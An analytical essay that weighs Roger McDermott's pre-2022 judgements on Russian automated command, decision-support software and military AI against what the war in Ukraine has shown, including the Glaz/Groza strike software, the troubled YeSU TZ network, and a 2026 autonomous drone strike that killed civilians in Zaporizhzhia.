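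Oleynikov and Chusov picture the armed forces' information as a block with three dimensions: the services and branches, the levels of command, and functions such as reconnaissance or supply. Every cell has to be able to exchange information with every other. Four services, three levels and five functions, for example, would make 60 cells and 1,770 possible pairs. A common standard would let engineers build one interface for each cell, instead of the separate translation they might otherwise need for each pair that has to communicate. Oleynikov and Chusov add that people and procedures have to be compatible as well as the technology, and that an enemy would attack the most important interfaces first.

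McDermott expected Russia to finish connecting the NTsUO to the headquarters below it only by about 2027. The source of this date is unclear, because his footnote cites a 2016 article in *Voennaya Mysl* whose title concerns modelling the "cognitive sphere" of reconnaissance targets. According to CSIS, Russia has since changed the plan and no longer prioritizes building one comprehensive system.

### Can software choose the plan?

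An annex to McDermott and Bartles's study reprints a 2012 post by a Russian military blogger called "dragon_first_ru". He was responding to generals who wanted YeSU TZ to help commanders choose a course of action, and he objected sharply to the whole idea.

The blogger imagines a battalion that has to seize a hill. To compare options such as a frontal assault, a flanking move or a night attack, the software would need numbers, such as how much the chance of success rises if two platoons go round the flank instead of one, or how much fighting power an exhausted company loses. He says that military science had no reliable figures for these questions, because hardly anybody had studied battalion commanders' real decisions and turned them into data.

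Even with the numbers, adding up scores can mislead. In the blogger's example, each plan gets up to five points per criterion, and the plan with the highest total scores zero for losses, so the battalion would take the hill and then be unfit to fight. A programmer could add a rule that rejects such plans, and the blogger's own procedure sends the commander back to revise the plan. It is harder to fix his other complaint, that higher headquarters had already used similar programs in exercises and got generic, cautious plans that an enemy could easily predict.

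The post's writer wanted software that would carry a human commander's decisions and fresh information to the troops much faster. But he wrote that leaving the commander merely to pick from a computer's options was "futile and indeed harmful". McDermott and Bartles are therefore only half right to introduce him as someone who believed that an algorithm-based command system was feasible.

AI has advanced greatly since 2012, and a model could now estimate many of the values that the blogger thought officers would have to supply, if it were trained on records of many battles or on realistic simulations. McDermott's article on the ISBU does not explain where the system's values came from, so we can't tell whether its designers had solved the blogger's problem or had just picked numbers.

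### The commander who waits

In an American headquarters, the staff works out several courses of action and the commander picks one. A Russian commander devises the plan himself, usually by adapting a drill his troops have rehearsed, and the staff checks the calculations and puts the plan into effect. McDermott and Bartles compare this to an American football team with a set of practised plays. The team can run any of them almost at once but does badly if it has to improvise.

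McDermott also thinks Russian commanders delay planning until they believe they have enough information, whereas NATO commanders start while reports are still arriving. The evidence for this is thin and comes largely from peacekeeping in the Balkans. If he is right, automation would help Russian commanders a great deal but also leave them more exposed.

To use invented numbers, suppose it takes three hours to gather the information and two to plan. A commander who waits for all the information before planning needs five hours, while one who plans as it arrives might finish in under four, even with some rework. An automated system that gathers the information in 30 minutes and halves the planning time would let the first commander finish in an hour and a half. But if the enemy then jams the network, the information may take three hours again or never arrive, and he isn't used to starting a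 plan without it.

McDermott expects that some Russian commanders in this position would not know how to begin, and that the others would feel they were deciding "partially blinded". Their subordinates would struggle too. NATO armies teach junior leaders the purpose behind an order so they can change the method when the situation changes or the radio fails. According to McDermott and Bartles, junior Russian commanders have little or no concept of this and receive explicit conditions for success instead. McDermott's network-centric study also lists a shortage of responsible sergeants and a lack of individual initiative among Russia's lasting problems.

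McDermott saw no sign that large exercises prepared commanders for a loss of information. The malware test at Tsentr-2019 does not contradict him, because it dealt with protecting a network rather than commanding without one.

His two accounts of the Russian process disagree in places. The 2020 study with Bartles describes the commander's staff as "small" and the process as less flexible than NATO's. The 2021 paper, which repeats much of the same text, calls the staff "weak" and the process more flexible. McDermott does not explain the changes. A small staff can still be good at its job, and McDermott and Bartles sensibly explain that the staff is small because the commander does much of the planning and drills reduce the rest. "Weak" makes the system sound more fragile than their evidence shows. The earlier claim about flexibility fits better with what he writes about drills and explicit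 orders.

### Had the speed "finally been achieved"?

In the decision-making paper, McDermott quotes the eighteenth-century general Aleksandr Suvorov on the value of a single minute in battle and says that Suvorov's emphasis on speed "has finally been achieved" through high technology. He admits in the next sentence that challenges remain, and says in the conclusion that only part of the force has the equipment.

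McDermott's statement is reasonable if he means progress since the war with Georgia, and he ends the paper with that comparison. Headquarters that had worked on paper now had electronic maps, digital radios and a shorter chain of command.

McDermott and Bartles's account from October 2020 does not support the claim that Russia could already plan faster than NATO. They report a Russian estimate that the most advanced foreign armies need eight hours to produce a battle plan, and a Russian goal of doing it in under six. Faster planning was therefore still a goal eleven months after the breakthrough article. The network-centric study, from about the same time, still listed problems in designing and producing an integrated automated system among the obstacles likely to persist. In May 2021 Tucker reported that analysts at CNA took a milder view and saw Russia making gains in networked command.

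McDermott's argument about fewer steps isn't enough to support the claim either, because a short process can still finish late if the commander starts late. McDermott also expected decisions to slow down at the top, where Putin had personally set objectives and followed operations in Syria.

The breakthrough McDermott described concerned the ISBU, a tool for district and army commanders, while most of his later doubts concern YeSU TZ and the brigades below. Both judgments could be right if Russia was ahead at the higher level but behind at the lower one. The ISBU still needs data from those brigades, however. If many of them are not connected, an army commander could get a ranked list of plans in seconds that doesn't account for a brigade having lost half its tanks that morning.

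## How well have his judgements held up since 2022?

The war in Ukraine has supported some of McDermott's judgements and cast serious doubt on others. Russian forces can now find and hit targets much faster, and drones carry out most strikes. But the faster targeting did not come from the integrated network he expected, and in July 2026 a Russian drone that apparently selected its own final target killed three people.

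### Do the failures of 2022 count?

Charles Bartles, McDermott's co-author in 2020, wrote the foreword to McDermott's book in the first weeks of the invasion. In the foreword, the Jamestown Foundation's *How to Evaluate the Modernized Russian Military's Performance in Ukraine*, he warned against judging the whole modernisation by what had gone wrong so far. A video of a burnt-out convoy can't show whether the entire supply system has failed or only one unit has. Good troops can also fail because of a bad plan, and Bartles thought Moscow might have expected so little resistance that it sent too few soldiers and tried to take everything at once. He also expected the General Staff to make changes almost immediately, so a lesson from one phase of the war might not hold in the next.

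Much of this has held up. A later forecast, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military Forecasting the Threat*, also describes Russia's initial performance as a deviation from its usual way of fighting. But a bad invasion plan can't explain why a radio network fails under jamming, and the evidence now covers almost five years of war, not just its early stages.

Bartles also wanted readers to measure the modernisation against Russian ideas rather than Western ones, namely those of the late Major General Vladimir Slipchenko, who thought that precision weapons and information would eventually win wars from a distance, without a conventional ground force. Russia looks no better by that standard, since it has spent years in a ground war of attrition. Slipchenko allowed that armies might fall back on older kinds of warfare, but this makes his theory very hard to refute.

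### Minutes instead of hours

The best evidence for faster command is a pair of programs called Glaz and Groza ("Eye" and "Thunderstorm"). Kateryna Bondar describes them in her 2026 study for CSIS. Nobody outside Russia seems to know who developed them. Pilot versions reached units in early 2024, and by August 2025 drone crews and artillery batteries were using them routinely. A strike goes like this:

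1. The drone operator puts a crosshair on the target and clicks once. Glaz, which runs on the drone's controller, works out the coordinates from the drone's own flight data.
2. The target appears on a map on a second soldier's tablet. Groza calculates the range, direction and elevation from stored firing tables.
3. An officer sends these figures to the gun crew.
4. The operator clicks on the spot where the first shell lands, and Groza corrects the aim.

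According to CSIS, this has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. Bondar does not say how many strikes were timed, so the figure may reflect only the faster ones. But the time has clearly fallen, and McDermott was right that software could make Russian fire much faster, although none of these four steps needs AI.

Planning above the level of the gun battery has changed less. According to Russian research cited by CSIS, commanders spend more than 55% of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. Software that halved all the other work would therefore cut planning time by less than a quarter.

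AI that can read and write military documents would therefore help a great deal, but it is Russia's weakest area. Engineers rate a technology's maturity from 1, for basic research, to 9, for equipment proven in use. Russian specialists put their military image and sound recognition at 6 to 9 and their text analysis at 1 to 3. CSIS found no certified military text system in operational use. Russian writers want AI to forecast losses and the pace of an advance and to suggest courses of action, with the commander making the final choice. McDermott reported something close to this as a breakthrough in 2019, but Bondar presents it mainly as a plan and finds little public evidence of how much AI Russian command systems contain.

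Politics also slows command. In RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* (July 2026), Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili argue that Russia adapts quickly in tactics and technology but very slowly in organisation. The Kremlin treats initiative by junior commanders as a potential threat, so it rewards obedience and accepts that this slows decisions. Russian forces can now find more targets at longer range than their headquarters can prioritise.

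Minniti and Pili also describe officers who tell superiors what they want to hear, pad supply figures to hide shortages and keep personnel records that do not match losses. False reports would mislead the ranking software McDermott described just as badly as missing reports.

McDermott expected some of this. He had already written about weak sergeants, a lack of initiative and Putin's personal involvement in operations. But in 2019 he mistakenly treated faster calculation as if it meant faster command.

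### The network that never arrived

McDermott expected Russia to finish linking its headquarters around 2027. That date has not passed, but the tactical part of the network works poorly. This part, YeSU TZ (which CSIS calls the Unified Tactical-Level Control System), had entered production by 2018. Later field reports described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and little resistance to jamming. McDermott also said that the 2016 exercise had proved the technology, and that judgement has not held up.

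Soldiers found their own replacements, marking targets and artillery positions in AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, and using Discord, a chat service for gamers, to share drone video and coordinate attacks. In early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated among Russian troops. The Russian authorities had banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it because they had nothing comparable. They probably wouldn't have taken these risks if they'd had a working YeSU TZ.

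CSIS blames organisation more than technology. State institutes that are good at building missiles lack the people and methods for modern software, and they still collect much of the information they need from users on paper questionnaires. In 2017, Oleynikov and Chusov complained about missing standards. The defence ministry now has standards for terminology, system architecture and communication protocols, and a common operating system, Astra Linux, but the standards still do not meet newer needs for interoperability.

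The ministry has since shifted its effort from one comprehensive system to programs for particular jobs, above all managing drones. Even there, Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that they were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine, which already had Delta, a system that provides a shared picture of the battlefield. McDermott compared Russia with NATO, so this does not directly refute him, but an army that trails Ukraine in this field is unlikely to be well ahead of NATO.

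Russia has not given up on a shared tactical picture. In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced Svod, a "tactical situational awareness complex" that is meant to bring battlefield information together for commanders. It is easy to mistake the announcement for the capability:

- **Announcement:** Officials said that work had been under way since 2024 and called Svod the next major step in building a digital system for tactical units.
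- **Trial:** They expected experimental use in the field to begin in autumn 2025. CSIS gives no results from it.
- **Use in the field:** Mass production and delivery to all operational units were to follow. There is no firm evidence that this had happened by late 2026.

Bondar cannot tell whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of earlier projects. Either way, its existence is evidence that YeSU TZ did not solve the problem. McDermott's joint judgement with Bartles has held up better than his own, because the two doubted that Russia would integrate its systems well before 2025 to 2030.

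Pavel Luzin, a Russian military analyst, was more sceptical from the start. In *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, he called communications and command the "Achilles' heel" of the armed forces. The undated article was written before the war, although it reads like a verdict on it. It mentions a deployment in autumn 2020, and RealClearWorld's *Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Army* (2021) linked to it on 29 March 2021. Luzin was therefore making a prediction, at about the same time as McDermott.

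He thought that poor training of officers and junior commanders would limit the new systems, and that AI might widen the gap between the equipment and the people using it. Many of the systems were not very compatible. He also thought officers would keep passing information and responsibility upwards until the centre had too much of both. When Russian peacekeepers left for Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, the NTsUO in Moscow directly managed their journey from their base to the airfield.

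Luzin also worried that an officer might follow a computer's recommendation to avoid blame, or ignore the system altogether because its designers did not understand battle. The war has so far provided little evidence about either danger, as few officers seem to have had such a system. Luzin's warnings about communications and compatibility have held up much better than McDermott's optimism of 2019.

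### Drones everywhere, robots in a few places

McDermott was right that uncrewed machines would become much more important. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces, says drones carry out up to 80% of fire missions and hit about 300 targets a day. He has an obvious interest in high figures, but CSIS also treats drones as the centre of Russian command software. Russia has also created a separate force for them, which is better evidence of commitment than any journal article.

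Most of these machines are not very autonomous, however, and need people to fly them. Units often compete for radio frequencies and jam their own side's drones, so the developers of Groza added a tool for reserving frequencies and planning routes. The battlefield is full of uncrewed machines, but it mostly doesn't match what Chekinov and Bogdanov imagined, or Orlenko's idea of a robotic infantry company.

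McDermott and his ICDS co-authors concentrated on ground robots, which have mattered much less than aircraft. Luzin expected ground vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded rather than fight. But he was too cautious about aircraft, expecting autonomous combat drones to remain rare for a long time.

Russia is now trying to make its drones more autonomous. In 2025 Belousov ordered a database of enemy losses caused by drones. A related system links each drone video to the operator's personal number, which lets instructors follow an operator's progress and makes results harder to fake. The same videos are also used to train AI. McDermott's older sources contain little about this kind of work.

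McDermott also saw a determined state plan behind Russian military AI. The state has kept its ambitions. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the armaments programme for 2027–2036 provides for broad use of AI in areas from nuclear forces to air defence and communications. But Bondar finds in her second study, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. These companies have more data than closed defence firms and can test their products more often. Small Wars Journal's notice of the study, published under the same title in 2026, adds that even limited AI can have real effects once units have tested it in combat and the army has adopted what works more widely.

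### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators told *The New York Times* that no human had picked its final target. According to their account, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone was programmed to fly to the petrol station and, once close, was meant to choose something to hit by itself, such as a propane tank, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached its target.

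The investigators' evidence varies in strength. The drone was flying in a group of about six, which sent no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. So nobody was steering them, but this does not show that they chose targets, because a simple missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The onboard computer provides stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts say that it held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

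That part of the case depends on Ukrainian officials and experts. *The New York Times* photographed Nvidia computer modules in the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The account is detailed and plausible. Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

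Whether this refutes the expectation that a human would keep the "trigger" depends on what keeping the trigger means, which McDermott and his ICDS co-authors left ambiguous. The attack is commonly described as fully autonomous, as in Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but a person chose the petrol station and sent the drone there. A human therefore held the trigger if that means authorising an attack, but not if it means approving the particular object that the drone would hit.

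The five authors deserve credit for warning that Russia might go further than its theorists suggested. Two of their reasons fit this case closely. Jamming does not stop a drone that needs no radio link, and sending such a drone to a petrol station in a city shows little concern for civilians.

But one experimental attack is not a general policy. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Until then, according to Meduza, both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets, in occupied Crimea. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

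Anna Nadibaidze, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks that talk of a "killer robot" misses what matters about the strike. In a November interview, Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), she turns from the drone to decision-support systems such as Svod, and to the Western chips and chatbots that Russian developers obtain despite sanctions. She judges that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat for that. McDermott's reports on AI tended to treat who was ahead as the important question, but the people at the petrol station were in danger from a system that did not work properly.

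Nadibaidze also advises caution with Russian military journals, McDermott's main source. The war has shown why, since little in the journals suggested that a hikers' map and an app by unknown developers would reach the troops before the official network did.

### After the headquarters is hit

McDermott has since turned to the question of how long a Russian headquarters, targeting system or supply network stays out of action after a NATO strike. He does not mention AI in his RUSI commentary of 7 September 2026, and there is no sign of a later article revisiting his claims about it, though he has written so much for newsletters that one could exist.

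He calls this "restoration tempo", meaning the time a damaged system needs before it works well enough, even if not as well as before, for the force to act with a purpose again. Suppose NATO silences a headquarters for 48 hours but needs three days to bring up the brigade that will exploit the gap. By the time the brigade attacks, a substitute headquarters is giving orders. Those orders may be slow and badly informed, but NATO has used its missiles and missed its chance.

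The idea has Russian roots. Burenok, the general who complained that people were calling simple programs AI, wrote in 2010 that a networked force would need "recoverability". Linking sensors, headquarters and guns makes a force faster but gives the enemy more connections to cut. In 2025 Gennady Vdovenko, of the General Staff's academy, and G. B. Ryzhov addressed the same problem under the name "combat stability", arguing that a command system has to keep functioning under attack or restore its functions quickly. Vdovenko later proposed making this a separate field of officer training, and said that a research group at the academy had been working on it since 2022.

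Before the war, McDermott doubted that Russian commanders would cope well when the flow of information stopped. In the RUSI commentary, however, he describes forces that have repeatedly rerouted, improvised and carried on, often at great cost. He may have underestimated them, or they may have learned during the fighting, and he does not say which. He does accept that Russian command changes slowly. The two views are compatible, because an army can be bad at making decisions and still resume making them quickly after an interruption.

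He now reads exercises differently. In 2019 he took Tsentr-2019 as evidence of new command software. Before Tsentr-2026 he told observers to look both for new systems and for how the Russians practised recovering from disruption. He thinks Russia's most dangerous adaptation may be "neither a platform nor a technology". In his Breaking Defense article of the same month, he also wants "reproducibility" to become a distinct measure of Russian capability.

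McDermott gives no measured recovery time for any Russian headquarters, so restoration tempo is still a proposal about what to measure. On 26 August, less than two weeks before the commentary appeared, a missile strike hit two Russian headquarters in occupied Donetsk. Militarnyi reported the deaths in *August 26 Strike in Donetsk Kills 39 Russian Soldiers, Including 27 Officers* (2026), but to judge the strike by McDermott's standard, we would also need to know how many hours passed before someone else took command.
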